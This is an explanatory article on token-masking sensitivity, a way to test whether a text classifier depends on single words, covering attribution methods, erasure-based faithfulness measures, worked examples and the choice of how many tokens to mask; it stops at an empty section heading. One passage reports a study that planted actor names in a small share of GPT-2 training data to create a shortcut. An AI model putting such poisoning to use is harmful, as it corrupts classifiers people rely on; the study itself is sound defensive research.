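# Token-masking sensitivity as a test of whether a text classifier depends on single words

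## What the test measures and where it came from

Token-masking sensitivity measures how much a text classifier's prediction changes when an analyst hides, one at a time, the words the prediction appears to depend on. Analysts use it to find out whether the classifier relies on a few individual words or on the whole text. The term has no standard definition, and several published measures differ only in detail.

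A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. The network receives the text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. It outputs a probability for each category and predicts the most probable one. For example, it might give a review a 0.94 probability of being positive and 0.06 of being negative. Masking a token means hiding it, for instance by replacing it with a neutral symbol, and running the classifier again. If masking the film's title lowers the positive probability from 0.94 to 0.55, the prediction depended heavily on the title.

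It would be a bad sign if a film-review classifier depended on a film's title, which doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the film. But if most of the training reviews of that film were favourable, a classifier can learn to treat the title as a positive word. It will then be right about most reviews of the film, but for a reason that fails on unfavourable ones. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, found this pattern with people's names in a simple word-counting classifier for film reviews. The word "spielberg" had a large positive weight, although naming a director isn't praise, and "seagal", after the martial-arts actor, had a larger negative weight than "failure". They point out that ordinary accuracy tests often miss the problem because the test reviews contain the same coincidences as the training reviews. The errors appear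 when the data change, for example if Spielberg makes a bad film. In toxicity detection, the same mechanism can lead a classifier to flag harmless comments about an ethnic group because abusive comments in the training data often mention that group.

Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task as intended. A small share of the training data is enough to create one. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) turned the language model GPT-2 into a sentiment classifier. They planted actors' names in about 0.3% of its training reviews, one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The classifier got 84% of positive and 70% of negative test reviews right with the original actors' names, but only 54% and 33% when the researchers swapped in the name tied to the opposite sentiment.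 With names planted in 1% of the training data, it misjudged every review that contained the misleading name. Eshuijs and colleagues expect shortcut behaviour where a model relies mainly on "isolated tokens" and not on context from the entire sentence. Token-masking sensitivity is an attempt to measure that difference.

An isolated local feature is a single word or short phrase that moves the prediction largely regardless of its context. It need not be a name. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, looked for words whose removal improved a sentiment classifier's prediction. One word high on their list was "revelatory", from a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The word does express praise, but the classifier erred by giving it too much weight in a sentence that was negative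 overall.

### Attribution scores

To find the important words to mask, an analyst can use an attribution method, which gives each token a score estimating how much it contributed to the prediction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the three methods relevant here in a common notation, where $S_c(x)$ is the network's output for class $c$ and $x_i$ is one of the numbers in its input.

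*Gradient times input* multiplies each input number by the slope of the output with respect to that number, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presents the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

*Integrated gradients* averages the slope along a straight path from a neutral baseline input $x'$, for text usually a vector of zeros, to the actual input:

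$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up exactly to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

*Occlusion* sets one input feature to zero, runs the network again and records the drop in score, $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i=0]})$, without computing gradients. This directly measures the effect of removing the feature, but each feature needs its own run.

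Integrated gradients averages slopes because the slope at a single point can miss an input's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced the method, gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a method that uses only the local slope gives no credit to the network's only input.

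Different explanation methods often produce different rankings for the same text, and there is no known correct ranking to compare them with. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this a paradox: checking an explanation requires precise knowledge of how the model behaves, but people ask for explanations because they lack that knowledge. Researchers have usually worked around this by erasing parts of the input and observing how the output changes.

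### Erasure as a check on explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. An explanation that highlights "wonderful" in a glowing review is plausible whether or not the classifier used the word. They treat a map of token scores as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered more, and erasure as a test of those claims. If the top-ranked words mattered, removing them should change the prediction. This reasoning assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing.

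The best-known measure of this kind came from image recognition. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to compare heatmaps, pictures that show which parts of an image drove a classification. They ranked small patches of the image by their heatmap score, overwrote them with random pixels one after another, most relevant first, and recorded the classifier's score $f$ at each step. Their summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

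$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right] \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ patches have been overwritten, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. A good ranking makes the score fall early, which leaves a large area above the curve. Samek and colleagues overwrote 100 patches, about 16% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three collections, and included a random ordering for comparison. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a heatmap method, performed best on all three. On one collection, a method based on plain gradients did worse than the random ordering.

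The same calculation works for text. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) uses a fragment of a film review as an illustration: "The beautiful images and solemn words". The paper's classifier gives the fragment a 0.991 probability of being positive, and integrated gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking these words one after another in that order, and keeping each one masked, lowers the probability to 0.976, then 0.964, then 0.717. The drops from the starting value are 0.015, 0.027 and 0.274. Dividing their sum by four, because the formula also counts the unmasked text, gives an AOPC of 0.079 for this fragment.

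DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought erasure into a standard benchmark for language. ERASER collects seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer, known as rationales. For the separate question of whether a model used the passages an explanation selects, the benchmark has two measures. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ gives to its predicted class $j$ on text $x$, and $r$ for the selected tokens:

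$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the selected tokens are removed and the rest are kept, so a higher value indicates a better explanation. Sufficiency is the fall when only the selected tokens are kept, so a lower value is better. For explanations that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues also delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results, as in AOPC.

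Their results for film reviews show what such figures can establish. A single classifier, with the same predictions throughout, received four different token rankings:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text, while attention is a set of weights inside the network. Since the classifier never changed, every difference in the table comes from the rankings. The two measures do not fully agree, as gradients score better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that this kind of reversal is possible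 between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third common measure. In their view, the choice of measure partly decides which explanation scores best, so it needs its own justification.

### From judging the explanation to judging the classifier

Researchers use AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare explanations of a fixed model. Token-masking sensitivity uses the same operation to test the classifier instead. The analyst takes the ranking of tokens as given and masks the top-ranked ones. A large change in the classifier's output suggests that it depends on single words, while a small change suggests that the evidence is spread across more of the text.

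Researchers used erasure to draw conclusions about models almost from the start. Samek and colleagues tracked AOPC while training one network and found that it rose along with accuracy, and they suggested that heatmap quality might help in assessing a network. Li and colleagues compared three sentiment classifiers by erasing single words and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. For "masterpiece", the importance score was 104 in the most accurate classifier, 32 in the next and 3.3 in the least accurate. They considered the greater sensitivity a merit because it suggested that the better networks focused on words that express sentiment. A high score on "spielberg" would be a defect, so judging whether sensitivity is good or bad requires knowing which words were erased.

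*FrenchNews-7* (2026) tests whether a classifier of French news articles relied on traces of the publisher instead of the subject matter. Integrated gradients ranked topical words such as "football" and "gouvernement" highest, and masking publisher names, bylines and section headers changed no prediction. But only four tokens in 199 articles qualified for masking, so the masking result is weak evidence. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) describes a method closer to token-masking sensitivity. GPS detects text that someone has altered to fool a classifier. It masks each of the 20 most important words separately, as token-masking sensitivity does, but records the change in the model's internal representation of the text instead of the change in its predicted probability.

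When masking is used to judge the classifier rather than the explanation, the score depends on two unknowns: the quality of the attribution and the classifier's dependence on single words. Suppose that masking the five top-ranked tokens of a review, one at a time, changes the probability by only 0.02 on average. The classifier may draw on the whole review, or it may depend almost entirely on the film's title, which the attribution method ranked ninth. The score is the same in both cases. Studies that compare explanations can remove one of the unknowns by keeping the model fixed, but an analyst who wants to learn about the model has no equally reliable ranking to keep fixed. Samek and colleagues had already warned that the two unknowns are hard to separate, since the quality of a heatmap depends on the classifier as well as on the method that produced it, and a random classifier will yield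 random heatmaps.

Masking tokens may produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's output may change for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that would distinguish between this effect, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. One response, known as ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to retrain the model on texts with the top-ranked tokens already removed. This deals with the unfamiliar input, but it is little help to someone who wants to know what an existing classifier depends on, because retraining produces a different classifier, which may use evidence that the first one did not.

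An analyst can rank tokens by occlusion, which means masking each token in turn and measuring how much the classifier's score for its predicted label drops. This ranking identifies every token that causes a large drop when masked alone. But the test makes the same measurement, so it can't serve as an independent check on the ranking.

Crothers and colleagues propose calling what masking-based faithfulness scores measure "sensitivity to iterative masking". This name describes the masking and the resulting change in output, but leaves open whether the model is interpretable or its explanation faithful. Their experiments led them to warn against using such scores to rank models by interpretability. "Iterative" means that the masking accumulates, as in AOPC, where each token stays masked when the next one is masked.

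Two quantities measure the separate and combined effects of a text's top-k tokens, the k tokens with the highest attribution scores. Token-masking sensitivity, $S_k$, is the mean absolute change in the predicted class's probability when each of these tokens is masked alone. The joint drop, $J_k$, is the fall in that probability when all k are masked together. It is ERASER's comprehensiveness applied to the top-k tokens. In the fragment about beautiful images and solemn words, $J_3$ is 0.274. $S_3$ can't be calculated from the published figures because only "beautiful" was masked alone, which changed the probability by 0.015. "Images" and "solemn" would each need to be masked alone too.

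## Computing the score step by step

To compute token-masking sensitivity, an analyst needs a trained classifier, a set of texts, an attribution method and a masking operator, which is the rule for hiding a token. The analyst follows these steps for each text $x$.

1. Run the classifier on the full text. Note which class it predicts and the probability of that class, $p(x)$. All later steps track this same class, even if masking makes another class more probable.
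2. Score every token with the attribution method and select the top-k tokens.
3. Mask one of them, run the classifier again and record how far the probability has moved.
4. Restore that token before masking the next, and continue until all k are done.
5. Average the k changes to get the score of the text, then average the scores of all the texts.

Write $T_k$ for the top-k tokens, $x_{\setminus i}$ for the text with only token $i$ masked, and $x_{\setminus T_k}$ for the text with all k masked. Then

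$$S_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in T_k} \left| p(x) - p(x_{\setminus i}) \right|$$

$$J_k(x) = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus T_k})$$

The joint drop $J_k$ takes one extra run of the classifier.

Step 4 separates this procedure from AOPC, whose late steps can reveal more about how a classifier handles heavily masked text than about the words. Crothers and colleagues masked the three top-ranked words of "The beautiful images and solemn words", which left the probability at 0.717. When they masked "The" and "and" as well, it climbed back to 0.860 and then 0.948, with only "words" left unmasked.

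Step 1 tracks the predicted class, which needs no labelled data. Li and colleagues tracked the correct label instead, because they wanted to find words that cause errors. With two classes, this choice affects only the sign of a change in probability, since one probability rises by as much as the other falls. With three or more classes, it can also affect the size of the change.

The analyst must also decide how to handle words that are split into pieces before they reach the classifier. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* adds up the attribution scores of a word's pieces and masks the whole word. Masking only one piece would leave a fragment from which the classifier might still recover the word.

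### A worked example

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "The plot drags but Streep is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The attribution method ranks "superb" first, followed by "drags" and "but".

| Masked | Probability of positive | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| "drags" | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| "but" | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| all three | 0.62 | 0.28 |

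With k = 1 the score is $S_1 = 0.35$. With k = 3 it is $(0.35 + 0.06 + 0.06)/3 = 0.157$. Keeping the minus sign on "drags" gives a signed mean of $(0.35 - 0.06 + 0.06)/3 = 0.117$. The joint drop is $J_3 = 0.28$, which is less than the drop from masking "superb" alone, partly because masking all three words also removes the criticism in "drags". If the three effects added up, $J_3$ would be 0.35.

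The two quantities can differ much more than this. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses small artificial models with four on/off inputs. One model outputs 0.7 if either of its first two inputs is on, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is on. With everything on, the output is 1. Switching off any single input changes nothing, so $S_4 = 0$, but switching off all four gives $J_4 = 1$. Another model requires both inputs of each pair to be on. The single changes are then 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, so $S_4 = 0.5$, while $J_4$ is still 1. The first model resembles a sentence from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022), "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", which stays positive if you remove any one adjective. An analyst who reports $S_k$ without $J_k$ can't detect such cases.

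### Signed or absolute changes

The sign of a change shows whether the hidden value counts towards the class or against it, as Robnik-Šikonja (2018) explains in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* for a general method that hides one input variable at a time. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, found that "bit" weakened the negative prediction for a negative review that used it to soften "disappointing". Signs also help to locate mistakes. Li and colleagues' list of words whose removal improved a prediction includes "lacks", from a favourable review beginning "what it lacks in originality it makes up for in intelligence".

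The definition of $S_k$ uses absolute values because signed changes can cancel. If one word raises the probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the signed mean is zero, the same as for a text in which no word matters. Token-masking sensitivity is meant to measure how far single words can move a prediction, so both changes should count. Saving the signed changes as well takes no extra computation.

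Taking absolute values also prevents noise from canceling out. Suppose every masking shifts the probability by 0.02, up or down at random. The signed mean will be near zero but $S_k$ will be 0.02, so a small positive score means little without a random-token control. If the output varies even when the text doesn't, as with a language model that samples its answers, the analyst also has to measure that variation. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) does this by comparing repeated answers to the original text with one another, then with answers to a version with one token changed. Only the difference between the two comparisons counts as sensitivity.

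The same choice comes up earlier, when ranking the tokens. A signed ranking puts "drags" at the bottom because the word counts against the predicted class. If "Streep" replaces it in the top three, and masking "Streep" gives 0.88, then $S_3$ falls from 0.157 to 0.143. Ranking by absolute attribution suits $S_k$ because it selects words with a strong effect in either direction. The case for a signed ranking is stronger with $J_k$, because masking the evidence against a class tends to offset the loss of the evidence for it.

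Gradient methods produce one number for each dimension of a token's embedding, which the analyst must merge into a single score. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) did this in two ways, using either the mean, which can be positive or negative, or the length of the vector, which is never negative. Kim and colleagues warn that positive and negative dimensions may cancel out when added, so a token that contributes can still score zero.

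### Mean, maximum or share of flipped labels

Including weaker tokens lowers the mean, which fell from 0.35 to 0.157 in the example. Averaging can also hide how much a model depends on a single input, as two more of Edin and colleagues' artificial models show. Each computes a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The second depends far more on a single input, but $S_4$ is 0.25 for both because each set of weights sums to 1. The largest single change is 0.4 for the first model and 0.7 for the second, so it does distinguish them.

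Some evidence from images suggests that the maximum detects what the mean misses. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) split each picture into 196 patches and removed them one at a time. They then divided the influence of the patches outside the labelled object by that of the patches inside, once using the average and once using the maximum. For pictures that one model classified correctly, the index based on averages fell from 0.64 for large objects to 0.37 for small ones, while the index based on maxima rose from 0.51 to 0.88. The index based on maxima also detected watermarks, which occupy only a few patches.

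A maximum rests on one measurement, and adding candidates can raise it but never lower it. A small object leaves more patches outside it to take the maximum over, which may explain part of the rise that Kang and colleagues report. Their maximum-based index for small objects also varied much more between pictures, with a standard deviation of 1.22 against 0.28. For text, it is probably sensible to use the mean as the score and report the largest single change next to it.

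Averaging over texts further dilutes the result. If masking a film title changes the probability by 0.5, but only one review in a hundred contains that title, it adds only 0.005 to the collection's average $S_1$. Shortcuts often appear in only a few texts, so the analyst should look at the highest-scoring texts individually.

A third option is to count how often masking changes the predicted label. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, gives two versions: the percentage of predictions that change when the single most important token is removed, and the average proportion of tokens one must remove, in order of importance, before the label changes. Label changes are easy to explain to outsiders and matter to users. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap parts of a network's internal state, allows such yes-or-no measures for confirming a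 finding but favors continuous ones for exploring.

Label flips are too coarse to measure sensitivity. Masking "superb" lowers the probability by 0.35 without flipping the label, since 0.55 is still positive, while a review that starts at 0.51 can flip after a change of 0.02. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the top token flipped at most 14% of predictions, even with recent attribution methods. They also tested how often each measure rated an explanation from a real attribution method above one made of random scores. For BERT, a widely used language model, comprehensiveness did so in 77% of pairs on average and the top-token flip in 8%. The second figure looks worse than chance because ties count as failures, and most pairs tie because neither removal changes the label. Flips also depend on what the classifier predicts for an empty text. If that prediction is positive,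 a positive review will be harder to flip than a negative one.

### Probability or log-odds

A classifier that predicts probabilities near 0 or 1 may get a low $S_k$ even though its internal scores react strongly to single words. Researchers call this saturation. It happens because the same change in log-odds, defined as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$, changes the probability less when $p$ is near 0 or 1. A fall of 2 in log-odds lowers a prediction of 0.99 by 0.06, to 0.93, but lowers a prediction of 0.70 by 0.46, to 0.24. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which raising a token's probability by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9999%, requires the network to raise that token's raw score, known as a logit, by 9.22.

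Because probability saturates at 1, a score of 0.90 can fall by up to 0.90 when a word that supports the prediction is masked, but can rise by at most 0.10 when a word that opposes it is masked. In the example, masking either "drags" or "but" changes the probability by 0.06. In log-odds, masking "drags" raises the score by 0.98 and masking "but" lowers it by 0.54, so "drags" has nearly twice the effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) similarly argues that measuring probability can miss the parts of a network that work against an answer.

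Kim and colleagues use a log-odds version of the single-token score, with logarithms to base 2:

$$\text{WoE}_i = \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(x_{-i})}{1-p(x_{-i})}$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, and WoE stands for "weight of evidence". *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an exact justification for the name in lending. If an applicant's record of revolving credit raises the estimated risk of default from 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the record's weight of evidence is $\log 2.25 = 0.81$. This equals the logarithm of how many times more likely that record is among defaulters than among otherwise similar non-defaulters, but only if the 10% figure is an average over the records that such applicants really have. Replacing the record with a zero or a code for "missing" does not produce that average,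 and neither does replacing a word with a mask symbol, so with ordinary masking the change in log-odds at best approximates the weight of evidence.

Log-odds can also exaggerate a token's importance. Kim and colleagues show a classifier that gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers the probability to 0.890. That is a drop of only 0.089, but the odds fall from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1, a fall of 1.75 in natural log-odds. Masking the comma therefore has almost as large an effect on the log-odds as masking "superb" in the invented review, which lowers them by 2.00. Rounding can also produce a probability of exactly 1, for which the log-odds are infinite. An analyst can avoid infinite values by working from the network's logits, whose difference is the log-odds when there are two classes.

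*How to use and interpret activation patching* finds that measures linear in the logits are usually more accurate than those based on probability. However, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that different models often have different logit scales, while probabilities always run from 0 to 1. $S_k$ uses probabilities for this reason and because most users of a classifier see them. If most predictions in a collection are above about 0.95, the analyst should compute the log-odds version as well. A low score on one scale and a high score on the other suggests saturation.

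### How the attribution method changes the score

The choice of ranking can change a masking score far more than it did in ERASER's film reviews. Zhou and Shah tested one sentiment classifier by deleting tokens cumulatively in the order given by each of several methods. The average drop in probability was 0.327 when they ranked tokens by the length of the gradient, 0.525 with integrated gradients and 0.682 with LIME, compared with 0.218 for a random order.

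No method comes out on top everywhere. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, masked the top-ranked tokens together in the language model Mistral-7B, which they had trained to classify sentiment. They compared integrated gradients with two methods that rank tokens by how much they shift the network's hidden states along its main patterns of variation. One uses principal component analysis (PCA), and the other is their own method, DMDINTEL. The figures are average drops in the model's confidence:

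| Ranking | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| PCA | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| DMDINTEL | 0.21 | 0.19 |

When words are ranked by integrated gradients, the model depends on the top-ranked words more than three times as heavily in negative texts as in positive ones. With the other two rankings, there is almost no difference.

Joshi and colleagues print word rankings for individual texts. One text is a complaint about a phone that ended up in the trash. For Llama-3.2-3B, the top word was "trash" according to SHAP, a method that estimates each token's average contribution across many combinations of tokens. It was "scheduled" according to integrated gradients, and "going" according to both PCA and DMDINTEL. An analyst computing $S_1$ would mask one of three words, depending on the method.

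Averaging over many tokens hides such disagreements. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, the mean shift in the internal representation of ordinary texts was 0.014 under all three rankings and 0.013 for words picked at random. These similar means don't show that the rankings were equally good, because the few words that matter have little effect on an average over 20 words.

The settings of an attribution method matter too. Zhou and Shah used an embedding of zeros as the baseline for integrated gradients, whereas Edin and colleagues used the same mask token as in their test. The second choice has the advantage that the ranking and the test represent a missing token in the same way. Reproducing an $S_k$ value requires knowing the attribution method, its baseline and how it merges dimensions.

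### Ranking by occlusion

When tokens are ranked by occlusion, the ranking and the test use the same numbers. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion achieves the best possible result on two published measures that remove tokens one at a time. One of these measures is the correlation between the attribution scores and the changes in output. Occlusion gives a perfect correlation because it defines a token's importance as the change in output, so the two sets of numbers are identical.

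The same reasoning applies to $S_k$. If the analyst ranks tokens by absolute change and uses the same masking operator throughout, $S_k$ is the mean of the k largest changes in the text. No other ranking can give a higher value, so a random-token control can never score higher, whatever the classifier.

This maximum is useful for judging the classifier, though. Occlusion always detects a word whose masking has a large effect by itself, while a gradient-based ranking may place the one word that matters too low, like the film title in ninth place in the earlier example. However, among 200 tokens, a few will produce large changes merely because the masked text is unusual input for the classifier, and occlusion will rank those tokens at the top. Longer texts produce more of these accidental results.

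Using different masking operators for ranking and testing reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that tests of this kind measure how similar two attribution methods are. They compared three methods on one BERT classifier: leave-one-out, which is occlusion by deletion; Marg, which averages over plausible substitute words; and HEDGE, which replaces the other words of the sentence with padding. When the test deleted the top words, leave-one-out scored best, with an AOPC of 0.541 against 0.477 for Marg. When the test substituted other words, Marg scored best, with 0.391 against 0.378 for leave-one-out. HEDGE came last in both tests, but came first in a third that Ju and colleagues designed, which replaced the unimportant words with padding.

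The problem affects the joint drop less, because occlusion never measures the effect of removing several tokens together. In Zhou and Shah's comparison, occlusion reached 0.509 on cumulative deletion, well behind LIME. An analyst can thus rank tokens by a gradient method for the main score, compute the occlusion maximum as a ceiling, and treat a large gap between the two as a sign that the gradient ranking has missed something.

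### Cost

The usual measure of computation is the forward pass, one run of the classifier on one text. Computing $S_k$ takes k + 1 passes, one for the original text and one for each masked copy, and $J_k$ adds another, for a total of seven when k = 5. The masked copies don't depend on one another, so the classifier can process them in a single batch.

Ranking the tokens often takes more computation than the test itself. A plain gradient needs one backward pass in addition to the original run. Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at every step. Crothers and colleagues used 30 steps, about as many as their computer's memory allowed, which would bring the total for k = 5 to 37 forward passes and 30 backward passes. Occlusion needs a forward pass for every token, but it then gives $S_k$ for any k without further passes.

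Whether occlusion or integrated gradients takes less compute depends on the length of the text. Chan and colleagues report averages of about 20 tokens for sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and 193 for IMDB film reviews. Including the original run and the joint drop, occlusion takes about 22 passes for an average sentence, fewer than integrated gradients. It takes about 195 for an average review, or 195,000 for a sample of a thousand.

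Searching for the most damaging order in which to mask tokens cumulatively takes much more computation. Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, and Edin and colleagues limited it to texts of up to 12 tokens or words. Beam search, their faster alternative, keeps only the few most promising orders at each step. Even when it keeps five, a 193-token review requires more than 90,000 passes.

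## Choosing how many tokens to mask

$S_k$ depends heavily on k. Suppose that masking one token of a text moves the prediction by 0.60 and masking any other token does nothing. If the attribution method ranks the influential token first, $S_1$ is 0.60, $S_5$ is 0.12 and $S_{20}$ is 0.03. This dilution occurs because each token without influence adds a zero to the average. An analyst who masks 20 tokens would get a score of 0.03 and might conclude that no single word matters, even though one word decides the prediction.

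The table compares this text with three other invented ones.

| Tokens that move the prediction | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $S_5$ | $S_{20}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, by 0.60, in first place | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| One, by 0.60, in second place | 0 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Three, by 0.20 each, in the first three places | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Twenty, by 0.03 each | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

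At k = 20, all four texts get the same score. At k = 5, the last text's score differs from the others, but the score is the same whether the classifier depends on one word or three. At k = 1, the analyst can distinguish these two cases, but only if the ranking is right. If the influential word is ranked second, the score drops from 0.60 to 0. Setting k = 1 also masks only one of the three influential words in the third text, so it misses two thirds of their effect.

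Most published studies mask a fixed number of tokens, mask a fixed share of the text, average results over several shares, or mask tokens until the predicted label changes.

### A fixed count

A fixed count suits an analyst who knows roughly how many words to look for. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists some values from earlier work. Bastings and colleagues used 1 and 2 because they were looking for specific shortcut words in a controlled experiment. Jesus and colleagues used 6 in a study of how explanations affect people's decisions about possible fraud. Krishna and colleagues used 11, a quarter of the average text length in their data. Only the first choice rests on an estimate of how many words the classifier might depend on.

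Kamp and colleagues also tested how k affects agreement between attribution methods. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the top k tokens chosen by six methods on texts averaging 21 tokens. LIME and a variant of SHAP agreed with each other most, especially at small k. Every pair that included integrated gradients or gradient times input was in the group that agreed least. For pairs with low or medium agreement, agreement rose with k, partly because two methods that each select nearly all the tokens must select nearly the same ones. A larger k therefore makes $S_k$ less dependent on the attribution method, but it also dilutes the score.

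Instead of fixing k, Kamp and colleagues used the attribution scores to set it for each text. They set k to the number of tokens whose score was higher than those of both neighbours and above the text's average. This made integrated gradients and gradient times input agree more with the other methods, and the advantage that some methods had shown at a fixed k disappeared. Conclusions about which methods agree therefore depended on the choice of k. For gradient times input, agreement was 0.10 higher than with a fixed k of 1, but only 0.01 higher than with a fixed k of 5, and there was no gain over larger fixed values.

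This rule is less suitable for $S_k$. It selected 4.5 tokens per text on average with the SHAP variant and 7.3 with integrated gradients. If one token moves the prediction by 0.60, the score would be about 0.13 with 4.5 tokens and 0.08 with 7.3, only because k differs. The rule also keeps only the highest-scoring token in a run of neighbours, so it may select "funny" from "not funny" and leave out "not". *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that earlier rules of this kind didn't explicitly handle negative attribution scores. $S_k$ needs those scores because it counts words that oppose the prediction.

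### A fixed share of the text

Masking a fixed number of tokens affects a larger share of a short text than of a long one. In the samples that Crothers and colleagues used, film reviews averaged 12 tokens and Wikipedia comments averaged 97, so masking three tokens would cover a quarter of an average-length review but only 3% of an average-length comment. Using a fixed share instead adjusts for text length. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) adopted the top 20% as a middle ground.

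However, masking a fixed share of the tokens makes sense only if the number of influential words grows with the length of the text. That may be true for a classifier that gathers evidence from the whole text. But a shortcut such as a director's name is one word in a short review and usually still one word in a long one. A 20% share is two tokens of the 12-token review and 19 tokens of the 97-token comment. If only one word in each text moves the prediction, and moves it by 0.60, the review scores 0.30 and the comment 0.03. With a fixed k of 3, both score 0.20. A fixed count is therefore better for $S_k$.

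The case for masking a share of the tokens rather than a fixed number is stronger with the joint drop $J_k$, which masks all the tokens together. Crothers and colleagues found that masking two top-ranked tokens of a short film review gave it an internal representation far from those of ordinary reviews. In longer comments, each masked token mattered less. A joint drop with k = 3 therefore tests short texts more harshly than long ones. Even $S_k$ has this problem to some degree, since masking one token hides 8% of a 12-token text but only 1% of a 97-token text. If a collection mixes short and long texts, the analyst should report results for each separately.

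Comparisons of joint drops must also mask the same share of tokens. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness naturally increases with the fraction of words removed, so a higher value at 20% than at 10% doesn't indicate a better explanation. The same problem arises when explanations differ in size. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares methods that score single tokens with methods that score longer spans, which cover more tokens for the same k. It therefore sets the number of masked tokens separately for each text and uses that number for every method.

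A threshold on the attribution score also lets k vary, but it works badly across texts of different lengths. Kamp and colleagues mention earlier work that selected all tokens scoring above 0.1, and point out that scores tend to shrink as texts get longer. With integrated gradients, this happens because the scores add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline. If that difference is 0.9, the average score is 0.075 in a 12-token text and 0.009 in a 97-token text.

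### An average over several shares

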